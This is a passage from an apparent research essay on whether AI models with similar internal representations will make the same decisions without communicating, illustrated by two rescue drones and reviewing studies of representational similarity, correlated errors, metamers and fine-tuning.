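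A more recent theory, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, covers whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski's introduction, *Condensation*, compares it to running an information desk with a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook's label lists the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any of a visitor's questions. Putting material that several questions share, such as differential equations, in its own notebook keeps the pile small. Eisenstat proved that two people who organise the same material nearly as well as possible end up with notebooks that translate into each other, at least approximately. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case. The ideal version again needs a lot of redundancy, since a single example must be enough to determine every concept that applies to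 it.

### Nearly equal predictions

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and concludes that they share concepts. The coordination argument needs the reverse inference, from shared representations to agreement. The agreement that the theorem assumes is also only about what the world is like, so two drones can assign the same probability to every possible state of the flood and still prefer different roofs.

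Models from different makers will not make exactly the same predictions either, and the theorem is much less tolerant of this kind of error. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, showed this. Suppose a cable carries a message of one million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The usual measure of the gap between two sets of predictions is the KL divergence, the average extra surprise from relying on one set when the other is correct. Here it is only about 50 bits, but Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and Bob's is empty.

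This example rules out the most natural extension of the theorem, in which a small KL divergence would always mean similar latents. How much that should worry us is debatable. Alice and Bob disagree about whether the cable works, which is the most important fact about it, so perhaps they ought to have different concepts. The post also describes another way to construct the latents. With these, the contents still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what the latents imply about the messages.

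Neural networks have the same difficulty. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) studied a broad class of models that includes language models. An earlier theorem concerns two such models with the same possible outputs, the same number of dimensions in their final representations, and identical output probabilities for every input. If one of them also uses every dimension of its representation, an invertible linear map converts one model's final representation into the other's, and a matching map translates the weights that turn the representation into outputs. The models then share both a representation and a way of reading it, but only because the theorem assumes identical behaviour. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) contains a similar result and leaves open whether the reasoning extends to earlier layers.

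The conclusion can fail when the output probabilities are close but not identical. Two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map brings their representations close together, because KL divergence gives almost no weight to very unlikely outputs. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the KL divergence hardly changes, but the word's logit, the raw score behind the probability, differs by about 7.

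Nielsen and colleagues proved that closeness in logits guarantees similar representations. A small KL divergence would guarantee closeness in logits if no output were too unlikely, but the bound is too loose to be of much use. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it multiplies the KL divergence by more than 20 million even in the most favourable case. Ordinary training reduces KL divergence, so two developers could train their models to give nearly the same answers and still have no guarantee that the models' representations match.

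### From shared concepts to a partner's choice

At most, these theorems could guarantee that every concept in drone A's model has an equivalent in drone B's, and that a translation *T* turns B's representation into A's. If both hold, what can B do with *T*?

B can understand what A refers to. If A radios "the roof just above the flood line" before the link fails, B has a concept that matches those words. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents could attach words to natural latents for this reason, though the agents would still have to work out which word goes with which latent.

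AI systems with similar representations may not need words to communicate. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes a system in which one language model sends another its final-layer representations instead of text, and a small trained adapter makes them readable to the receiver. According to the survey *The Latent Space* (2026), researchers can also train a shared space for models of different designs without changing the models. Compatible representations therefore make communication easier, but they don't replace it, because the systems still need a working channel and an adapter that someone trained in advance.

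Predicting A's choice in silence is harder. Suppose for simplicity that both drones receive the same image *x*. The translation gives *r*(*x*) = *T*(*r*′(*x*)), so A's choice is

*d*(*r*(*x*)) = *d*(*T*(*r*′(*x*))).

B can compute *r*′(*x*) with its own model, but it also needs the translation *T* and A's decision rule, *d*. Proving that a translation exists does not produce one, so someone has to fit *T* beforehand, as with the linear maps between language models. The decision rule *d* does not appear in the theorems.

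Without some knowledge of *d*, knowing the rest doesn't help drone B predict A's choice. Suppose A's representation distinguishes four situations, and in each of them A can choose the school roof or the football pitch. There are 2⁴, or 16, possible decision rules. In any given situation, eight of them choose the roof and eight choose the pitch. Knowing A's representation perfectly doesn't rule out any of them. Consistent with this, Klabunde and colleagues conclude that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer explains the difference. Drone B therefore needs to know about A's final layer as well as its representation.

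In practice, B does know something about *d*. A's maker wanted a drone that works, so B can discard any rule that would land it on open water. As before, B can infer little from A's competence when neither site is clearly better.

A track record helps more, and shared representations make it much more useful. Suppose B knows that A lands on a wet roof only if the water is shallower than some limit between 0 and 100 centimetres. Every landing or refusal on record narrows the range. If each case happens to fall in the middle of the remaining range, ten are enough to find the limit to within a millimetre. B can learn this quickly only because its concept of depth matches A's. If B's model grouped roofs by colour and ignored depth, the same ten decisions would look arbitrary.

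B can therefore often use shared concepts to predict what a partner it knows will do. When the drones see different images, A's choice must also depend only on features that B can infer from its own view, which include the flood level but not the crack. A must also not be trying to predict B at the same time, because A's decision rule would then contain a model of B that B would need to know as well. If A comes from a maker whose drones B has never encountered, B may be able to reconstruct exactly how A represents the school roof and the football pitch but still be unable to predict which one A will choose.

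## How the same representation can lead to different decisions

The third premise is that models with the same information make the same decisions. To test it under the most favorable conditions, suppose that both drones represent the flooded town with the same numbers. Each landing site gets two numbers between 0 and 1, one for nearness to the hospital and one for openness, meaning how free the site is of wires and trees. The school roof is (0.9, 0.4) and the football pitch is (0.5, 0.8), so the roof is closer to the hospital but the pitch is more open.

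Drone A's maker wants fast deliveries, so it weights nearness at 0.8 and openness at 0.2. Drone B's maker has lost drones to power lines, so it reverses those weights.

| | School roof | Football pitch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Roof |
| Drone B | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74 | Pitch |

The two drones' representations are identical, so no measure can find a difference between them, yet the mission still fails. Neither drone has misread the town. Ideal decision rules, in Almudévar and Ortega's sense, would extract the same facts about both sites, but those facts do not include how much openness is worth.

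A small difference between the two rules is enough. If the weights add up to 1, a rule chooses the roof whenever its weight on nearness is above 0.5, so makers who chose 0.51 and 0.49 would send their drones to different sites. The example does need a trade-off, because if one site were at (0.9, 0.8), every rule with positive weights would choose it.

### When similarity does secure the same choice

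Now suppose the drones share a decision rule but their representations differ slightly. If the rule is linear, we can calculate exactly how much the representations can differ without changing the choice. A linear rule has a list of weights *w*ₖ for each option *k*. It multiplies each weight by the corresponding number in the representation *z*, adds the products to get the option's score, *w*ₖ · *z*, and picks the option with the highest score.

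Let *z* be drone A's representation and *z*′ drone B's, and let the straight-line distance between them be at most *e*. If A chooses option *i*, its lead over a rival *j* is (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ) · *z*. For drone B, the same lead is

(*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ) · *z*′ = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ) · *z* + (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ) · (*z*′ − *z*).

The last term is the effect of the difference in representation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two lists is never larger than the product of their lengths, so this term can reduce the lead by at most *e* times the length of *w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ. Drone B therefore makes the same choice as A if, for every rival *j*,

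(*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ) · *z* > *e* × |*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ|.

In the two-site example, suppose both drones use A's weights and the whole scene is represented by four numbers, (0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8). The weights are (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) for the roof and (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2) for the pitch, so the roof scores 0.80 and the pitch 0.56, a lead of 0.24. The difference between the two lists of weights has a length of about 1.17. Dividing 0.24 by 1.17 gives about 0.2, so the drones will make the same choice as long as their representations are no more than about 0.2 apart.

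Suppose drone B puts the roof's nearness at 0.8 and the pitch's at 0.6. The distance from A's representation is 0.14, so the lead must exceed 0.14 × 1.17, or about 0.16, which it does. B scores the roof at 0.72 and the pitch at 0.64, and both drones land on the roof. If B instead puts both nearness values at 0.7, the distance is 0.28 and the lead must exceed 0.33, which it doesn't. B now scores the roof at 0.64 and the pitch at 0.72, so A lands on the roof and B lands on the pitch.

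Two systems can fail the condition and still agree. If B read both nearness values 0.2 too low, the distance would again be 0.28, but the errors would cancel and the roof would keep its full lead. The condition has to allow for the worst direction of error because the distance measures only the size of the error.

The condition depends on the distance between the representations of this particular input, whereas the usual similarity scores, such as CKA and neighbour overlap, describe a whole collection of inputs. Those scores also don't capture how the condition becomes stricter as the options get closer. If the roof led by only 0.01, the representations would have to lie within 0.009 of each other, and at an exact tie they would have to be identical.

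For two drones to follow the same rule, they must also apply its weights to the same coordinates. Suppose drone B stores openness first and nearness second, but applies A's weights in A's order. It scores the roof at 0.50 and the pitch at 0.74, as if it had the opposite priorities. CKA would still be 1, because it ignores the order of the neurons. Klabunde and colleagues warn against using such measures on outputs because they would treat two models that are each certain of a different answer as equivalent.

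A language model's last step is a linear rule of this kind, with one list of weights for each possible word. The condition therefore applies to the choice of a single word if *z* is the final representation. If *z* comes from an earlier layer, the decision rule includes all the later layers, which are not linear and may enlarge a small difference.

### A proof that representation and function can separate

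The drones' weights were chosen to make a point, and perhaps training ties a network's representation more closely to its function, that is, to the output it gives for each input. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for about the simplest network that has a representation at all. It has two layers, both linear. The first multiplies the input *x* by a table of weights *W*₁ to produce the representation, and the second multiplies that by another table, *W*₂:

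output = *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

The output depends only on the product of the two tables. For any invertible table *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ changes the representation but not the outputs. For example, a drone could triple its nearness numbers and divide their weight by three. It would make the same choices, but sites that differ in nearness would be farther apart in its representation. Changing *W*₂ alone changes the function but not the representation, which is how drones A and B differ.

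Braun and colleagues derived equations for every pair of tables that solves a task as well as possible, and sorted the solutions by how much their representations can vary. The least constrained solutions allow almost any representation. For a network that had to place items in a hierarchy, the researchers found optimal weights that arranged the items' representations in the shape of an elephant. In another test, they changed the weights at random while keeping them optimal. A decoder they had fitted to the original representation soon stopped working, although the network's outputs hadn't changed.

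The researchers also tried this on a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to read handwritten digits. They changed its activations on 1,024 images until the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

Trained networks don't usually contain elephants, so something must favour more sensible representations. Accuracy on new data does not, according to the proofs, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. Consider a network with one hidden neuron that should output whatever number it receives, so its two weights, *a* and *b*, must multiply to 1. If independent random noise with variance *σ*² disturbs each weight, the expected squared error on an input of 1 is

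*σ*²(*a*² + *b*²) + *σ*⁴.

With *a* = *b* = 1, the first term is 2*σ*². With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, it is about 100*σ*², because a large representation magnifies every error in the weights that read it. The two networks behave identically when there is no noise.

Braun and colleagues proved that, for the full two-layer network with suitably scaled noise, the expected error depends on the sum of squares of the representations plus the sum of squares of *W*₂. All solutions that minimise this total have the same table of similarities between inputs, which is determined by the training data. Two networks that learn the same task and are as robust as possible to weight noise must therefore have matching representations. In the digit-reading network, versions with rescaled or superfluous neurons also lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the original.

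This restores a link from function to representation, but the coordination argument depends on inferring function from representation, and that inference fails even for these robust networks. Suppose drone A learns to output (1, 0), meaning the roof, for some images and (0, 1), meaning the pitch, for others. Drone B learns from the same images with the two outputs swapped. The swap doesn't change how similar any two target outputs are, so the paper's formula gives both drones the same similarity table. Their representations match and both are as robust as such a network can be, but they choose opposite sites every time. We can still infer from the matching table that they divide the images into the same two groups.

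The proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, and the nonlinear tests used small networks that the researchers deliberately altered. Braun and colleagues do not address which solutions ordinary training reaches, though they note that it may favour small weights. The results show that a network's representations and its function can vary independently, but how often this happens in large models still has to be measured.

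### What happens in language models

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for this separation in 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems, 200 each in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Most of the results come from the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, which form 91 pairs.

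Each model was divided into stages using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from one layer's representation whether the model will answer correctly. Layers before the first one where the probe beat chance counted as pre-decision, and the rest as post-decision.

| Comparison | CKA in the first case | CKA in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| Before or after the decision stage | 0.875 | 0.274 |
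| Problems with different or same answers | 0.951 | 0.906 |
| Hard or easy problems | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| Hard or easy problems, mathematics only | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Untrained or trained models | 0.864 | 0.612 |

The fall after the decision stage exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode a problem similarly but differ in how they turn the encoding into an answer. Drones A and B do the same with their two sites.

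The comparison of answers is the result that is hardest to reconcile with the third premise. In the middle layers, two models' representations were more alike on problems where their answers differed than on problems where their answers matched. They were most alike (0.959) on problems that both models got wrong.

Similarity was also higher on hard problems (solved by at most four of the 14 models) than on easy ones (solved by at least ten). Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems the models spread their attention more evenly over the input words, so each computes something close to the same average. In six models, they found that attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to resemble each other. They say they came up with this explanation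 after seeing the result.

Another experiment tested whether the models use the information they share. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the relevant directions from the representations, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a broader test. This could mean that two models can encode the same fact without either using it, but the evidence is weak because the probe had found little shared information to remove.

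### How far to trust the measurements

The fall to 0.274 may not reflect a decision, because the probe could predict whether a model will be right by detecting how hard the problem looks, before the model has settled on an answer. All the representations come from the last word of the input, so the "post-decision" layers are late steps in processing the question, and the comparison includes nothing from when the model writes its answer. In a separate analysis, the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

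Other work finds more agreement late in the network. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared 24 language models by neighbour overlap and found that layers at the same relative depth tend to match throughout the network. For one web text, a late layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and a late layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B shared six of their ten nearest neighbours among 2,047 other texts. The texts were ordinary web pages, though, and the models were not solving problems.

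In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked one language model to imagine the scenes in picture captions. The model's average representation matched a vision model's better over the text it wrote (0.410) than over the prompt (0.184). Comparing one language model with a vision model can't show that language models agree with each other while they write, but the result is some evidence against the idea that shared structure generally disappears once generation begins.

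CKA's sensitivity to the number of inputs causes a different problem. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated random representations. If each has *P* neurons and there are *N* inputs, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ *P* / (*P* + *N* + 1).

With 3,000 neurons, unrelated representations would have a CKA score of 0.79 on 800 problems and 0.94 on 200. If two models gave the same answer to 500 problems and different answers to 300, unrelated representations would score 0.86 on the first group and 0.91 on the second, a gap about as large as the one between 0.906 and 0.951. Usama and Chang note that the sizes of their two groups vary between pairs of models, so unequal sizes could be producing or hiding part of the effect. Real representations vary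 in fewer directions than random ones, which lowers the chance level, but the raw difference is still hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues used a debiased version of CKA that removes this dependence on the number of problems.

The difficulty result is more reliable because the groups were similar in size, with 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones. By the same formula, the size difference accounts for less than 0.01 of the 0.067 gap. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). The exception for mathematics is less certain because the groups within a single subject are smaller and may be less balanced.

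Untrained networks may spread their representations over more directions, which would raise their CKA by chance, but their neighbour overlap was also higher than that of trained models (0.592 against 0.435). This is possibly because a network with random weights still preserves information about which texts share words. If so, two untrained models resemble each other because both reflect the texts' wording, and training replaces some of that similarity with something more specific to each model.

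Even a perfect version of CKA would not be enough to check the margin condition, because it gives one score for a whole group of problems. The condition depends on the distance between the representations on each problem and on the lead of the chosen answer. Models may well disagree mostly on problems where their top answers are nearly tied. On those problems, even very similar representations can lead to different choices.

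The models were also fairly weak. The 14 smaller ones solved between 24.5% and 70.9% of the problems. The two largest solved about 80%, but they appeared only in the difficulty analysis, where including them barely changed the result. The Platonic hypothesis concerns what happens as models become more capable, so its defenders can reasonably ask for the same measurements on stronger systems. For now, the safest conclusion is that these models often gave different answers despite high CKA scores in the middle layers.

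### Does similar training produce similar decision rules?

A defender of the third premise can reply that decision rules matter but converge too. Developers train on overlapping data with similar methods, so whatever makes the representations *r* and *r*′ similar may also make the decision rules *d* and *d*′ similar. *Utility Engineering* (2025) supports this directly, finding that larger models' preferences between outcomes were more strongly correlated with one another. It suggests that shared training data cause the correlation, and that models' evaluations converge as their descriptions of the world do.

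Shared mistakes are useful evidence here because the truth can't explain why two models pick the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as capability increased, and that this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at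 0.1 to 0.3.

Two models may give the same wrong answer simply because it is a tempting one. Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to correct for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would coincide anyway. The remaining agreement was modest, about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. It was no higher for pairs whose answers to open-ended questions were closest in meaning than for pairs whose answers were furthest apart.

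For coordination, however, this correction discards useful agreement. If every model chooses the same tempting option, the drones land together, whether the question or the models made it tempting. The uncorrected 60% is therefore a better measure of coordination, though in the other 40% of joint errors the models chose different options.

Studies of models' values are more relevant than studies of exam mistakes to choices where neither answer is wrong, and they show substantial disagreement as well as some agreement. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) tested models on dilemmas and found that every developer's flagship model ranked privacy first or second among its values. But within some model families, variants differed greatly in how they ranked care, freedom and learning. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Sachdeva that used everyday moral dilemmas from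 an online forum. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, but the models agreed little with one another. Fine-tuning is probably one source of such differences, since *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that it moved different models' values in different directions.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape et al., 2026) is the most direct test of whether similar models work well together. The researchers paired 23 open models in all 276 possible ways, including each model with itself, and had them play four games that reward cooperation. Pairs with more similar representations, as measured by CKA, did better in all four. In a word-guessing game, one model gave a one-word hint and the other guessed the secret word from that hint and the word's first letter. Correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least similar pair to the most similar.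 The effect persisted after the researchers controlled for model size, shared family and differences in general ability.

These results support the coordination argument as a whole more than its third premise. In two of the three games with numerical choices, similarity still predicted success after Potter and colleagues controlled for how far apart the choices were, and the difference in choices had no significant effect. That is hard to explain if similarity works by making decision rules alike, because similar models should then succeed by making similar choices. The link between similarity and success was also strongest in the first third of the layers, far from the decision. Potter and colleagues suggest that a shared grasp of what words mean is what helps, which makes sense when one player has to interpret the other's hint, but the drones have no hint to interpret. In the other three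 games, each model saw its partner's choice and reasoning after every round, but the drones can't see each other's choices or reasoning. Since nobody varied similarity while holding everything else fixed, some unmeasured feature of the models' training could explain both the similarity and the cooperation.

Better evidence for the reply would come from choices that involve trade-offs. A researcher could show models from different makers thousands of pairs of landing sites in which neither site is better in every respect, and estimate the weight each model gives to nearness. If one model gave it 0.80 and another 0.75, they would disagree only where the pitch's advantage in openness was between three and four times the roof's advantage in nearness. A narrow range of weights across models from unrelated makers would strongly support the reply, especially if the range narrowed as models improved.

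Researchers could also test the decision rules by stitching drone B's representation to drone A's rule. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that similarity between two representations can limit the error this introduces. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that stitching can succeed even between networks that rely on different visual cues, so the test would need images in which the cues conflict. The test should also compare individual choices, not only accuracy.

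If the rules turned out to be the same, the researcher could translate both drones' representations into common coordinates and measure the distance and the lead on each test flood. The drones would be certain to choose the same site in every flood that met the margin condition, so the share of floods that met it would be a lower bound on how often they agree in the test.

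## What models ignore, and how fine-tuning changes it

Drones A and B would see the flooded town from different places and in different light. Even with identical decision rules, they can agree reliably only if the fourth premise holds, namely that their models ignore the same differences between inputs and still do so after each owner fine-tunes its model.

### Two ways to ignore a difference

As in the weather forecast example, a model can ignore a difference between two images, *x*₁ and *x*₂, in its representation, so that *r*(*x*₁) = *r*(*x*₂). It can also ignore the difference only in its decision, so that *d*(*r*(*x*₁)) = *d*(*r*(*x*₂)) even though *r*(*x*₁) and *r*(*x*₂) differ.

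Suppose the school roof looks orange at sunset. Drone A's early layers correct for the light, so the roof gets the same numbers for nearness and openness as at noon. Drone B adds a third number, for tint, which is 0.7 at sunset and 0 at noon, but its decision rule gives tint a weight of zero. If both drones use A's original weights for nearness and openness, they score the roof 0.80 at any hour and the football pitch 0.56.

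The drones behave identically until their owners fine-tune them. Suppose both owners use a set of photos in which most of the unsafe roofs happen to appear in evening light. Drone B already has a number for tint, which seems to predict danger in these photos, so training only has to change one weight. If that weight becomes −0.5, the roof's score at sunset falls to 0.45, while the pitch, which is in the shade, keeps its 0.56, so B now lands on the pitch. In drone A, tint can't affect the choice until training changes the early layers that remove it. Fine-tuning can therefore more easily make a decision depend on a difference that the model already records, and nobody could have seen this risk in the drones' earlier behaviour.

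### Inputs that one network treats as the same

Suppose drone A recognises dry roofs by their pale colour and drone B by their rough texture. If every dry roof in the test set is both pale and rough, the two representations may get a perfect CKA score. The drones would disagree about a dark, rough roof, but the test set doesn't contain one.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a way to build the missing inputs. They give cars driven by different deep learning systems as one reason to want such a test. It has four steps:

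1. Give an ordinary image *x* to the first network and record its representation, *r*(*x*).
2. Start from an image *x*′ made of random pixels, and adjust the pixels little by little to shrink the distance |*r*(*x*′) − *r*(*x*)| until the first network represents the two images almost identically.
3. Do this for 1,000 images, so that each has a "twin".
4. Give the originals and the twins to the second network, and compute the CKA between its representations of the two sets.

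A score near 1 means the second network represents the twins much as it represents the originals. The score can depend on which network comes first. For example, a broken network that gives every image the same representation ignores everything that a working network ignores, but the reverse isn't true. Ordinary CKA gives the same score in either order, so it can't show this asymmetry.

There is also a worst-case version, in which the researchers adjust the pixels to shrink

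|*r*(*x*′) − *r*(*x*)| − |*r*′(*x*′) − *r*′(*x*)|.

This keeps each twin close to its original for the first network while pushing the two as far apart as possible for the second.

Nanda and colleagues tested pairs of small image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Where the table gives two figures, there is one for each direction.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
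|---|---|---|
| CKA on ordinary images | 0.967 | 0.937 |
| Shared-invariance score | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.934 and 0.939 |
| Worst-case score | 0.085 and 0.064 | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| Twins that both networks label alike | 52% and 35% | 89% and 90% |

The two networks with standard training look almost interchangeable when measured by CKA, yet they agreed on the label of only about half of the twins in one direction and a third in the other. The later layers, which are closer to the decision, shared fewer invariances than the early ones. Drones from competing makers differ in much more than their starting point, which was the only difference between these two networks.

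Adversarial training uses images with small alterations designed to cause mistakes, so that the network learns to ignore such alterations. It raised the shared-invariance score to about 0.93 but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.0% to 80.4%. The two makers might also have to use the same method. When Nanda and colleagues compared three methods that gave similar accuracy and robustness, the networks' shared-invariance scores were often only about 0.5, although two of the methods produced more similar networks.

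Adversarial training barely changed the worst-case score. Nanda and colleagues consider that score too pessimistic for comparing models, and for most purposes they are right. Finding the worst-case images takes a deliberate search with access to both networks, and a drone is very unlikely to encounter one by chance. But a guarantee would have to explicitly exclude these images.

Even the ordinary score is only indirect evidence about the drones, because the twins begin as random pixels. Two networks may disagree about such images even if both ignore glare and camera angle. A more relevant test would use many photographs of the same roofs, taken from different positions and in different weather, and check whether each drone's choice stays the same.

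### Metamers

Vision scientists use the word metamers for stimuli that differ physically but look the same. Researchers now also use it for inputs like the twins, which differ but produce the same activations in a network. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report that other networks usually recognised fewer than 20% of the metamers they built from the late layers of a single network. Feather and colleagues (2023) tested people, who sorted metamers from more than a dozen vision networks into 16 categories. Their accuracy on metamers from deep layers was close to chance.

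Lukas and colleagues then built each metamer on several networks at once, switching between them every few steps so that the finished picture had to match the original for every network. Average recognition of late-layer metamers rose to about 42%. The improvement was clearest for convolutional networks and weaker for transformers. One group of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks often failed to recognise.

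This suggests that networks share some invariances, probably those the task requires, and that each also has its own. A picture that must work on four networks can rely only on what all four ignore, so it is more likely to work on other networks too. The fourth premise may well be true of the shared invariances.

The apparent size of that part depends on how researchers search for it. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search that does not use gradients, the calculations that normally guide the adjustment of pixels. It found images much further from the originals than metamers are. Yet for the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised far more of these images than of the metamers. The low recognition rates for metamers are therefore partly a result of the search method, and they don't measure the proportion of all invariances that networks share.

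A counting argument from Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, helps explain why typical and worst cases can be so different. If an input consists of *n* numbers and the representation responds to small changes in *k* independent directions, then small changes in the other *n* − *k* directions have almost no effect on it. Xu and colleagues use this to study networks that process graphs, such as papers linked by citations. They found very different graphs that produced the same activations, and changing the networks' design and training only partly reduced the problem.

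The same counting applies to cameras. A colour image with a million pixels contains 3 million numbers. If each drone's representation responds to 1,000 directions, each drone ignores 2,999,000, and both ignore at least 2,998,000 of the same ones. So a small change picked at random from those that drone A ignores will hardly affect drone B either. But there may be up to 1,000 independent directions that A ignores and B does not, and a deliberate search can find them. The argument covers only small changes, so it does not apply to two views of a town from different positions, which differ a great deal.

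### Information that the answers don't use

Two models can represent the same facts and still use different ones. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared what six open language models represent with what they answer, before and after post-training. The main task for the models, which had 4 to 12 billion parameters, was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock trained probes to predict the author from each model's internal representation, and separately asked the model.

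The study measures both by their sensitivity, written *d*′. Pick one AI text and one human text at random, and let *p* be the chance that the AI text gets the higher score for being written by AI. Then

*d*′ = √2 × *z*(*p*),

where *z*(*p*) converts the probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives *p* = 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0. A sensitivity of 1.35 corresponds to *p* = 0.83, and a negative value means that the scores tend to put the texts in the wrong order.

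The probes had a median sensitivity of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper extracts and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Most of the models' own answers had sensitivities much closer to zero, and many were negative. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a sensitivity of −1.01 on the newspaper extracts, so the AI text got the higher score in only about 24% of pairs. Larger models had this problem too. In pilot work, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI-written, respectively, although Opus's confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones fairly well.

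Post-training lowered the average sensitivity of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons, by a mean of 0.34. Sensitivity fell with all three versions of the prompt in only 8 of the 18.

Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", gave the opposite result. Probes recovered the truth of these statements perfectly or almost perfectly from every model, before and after post-training. But when the base version of the model Apertus judged them, its answers had a sensitivity of −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised this to 4.54, the highest value the test allowed. In another model, OLMo 2, sensitivity rose from 0.80 to 3.36. Two of the six base models already judged the negated statements perfectly, so post-training could not improve their scores.

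The training data may explain why the two tasks went in opposite directions. In OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge who had written a text. Laubrock tested this explanation directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 labelled authorship judgments of news articles. The table shows how sensitive the answers were afterwards.

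| Texts | Conversations only | Random labels added | Correct labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| News similar to the training articles | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper extracts | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than guessing on chat messages, because some features typical of AI-written news are more typical of human-written chats than of AI-written ones. A probe trained on news in the original base model also ranked the chats in the wrong order. Its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels.

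New probes recovered authorship from the fine-tuned models about as well as from the base model. The 2,000 examples had mainly changed which recorded information the models used in their answers. Fine-tuning on the conversations alone did not reproduce the fall that followed OLMo 2's official post-training, so the cause of that fall is still unknown. But the experiment shows that an owner can change what a model's decisions depend on with little data.

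Laubrock tested whether fine-tuning leaves the representation *r* alone and changes only the decision rule *d* by swapping internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of a model as they processed the same prompt. For authorship, swaps halfway through the network had almost no effect if they involved only the text being judged, but swaps at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the full change.

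The result was different for negated statements in OLMo 2. When Laubrock inserted the fine-tuned model's states for the statement itself into layer 12 of the 32-layer base model, the base model gained 82% of the fine-tuned model's improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the new representation.

### How fine-tuning changes sensitivity to wording

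A language model should usually ignore how a request is worded. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested this with three sizes of Qwen3. The models had to decide whether a passage answers a search query, and Choi worded the instruction in ten ways. Choi measured each model's sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of its ranking score across the ten versions. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the instruction.

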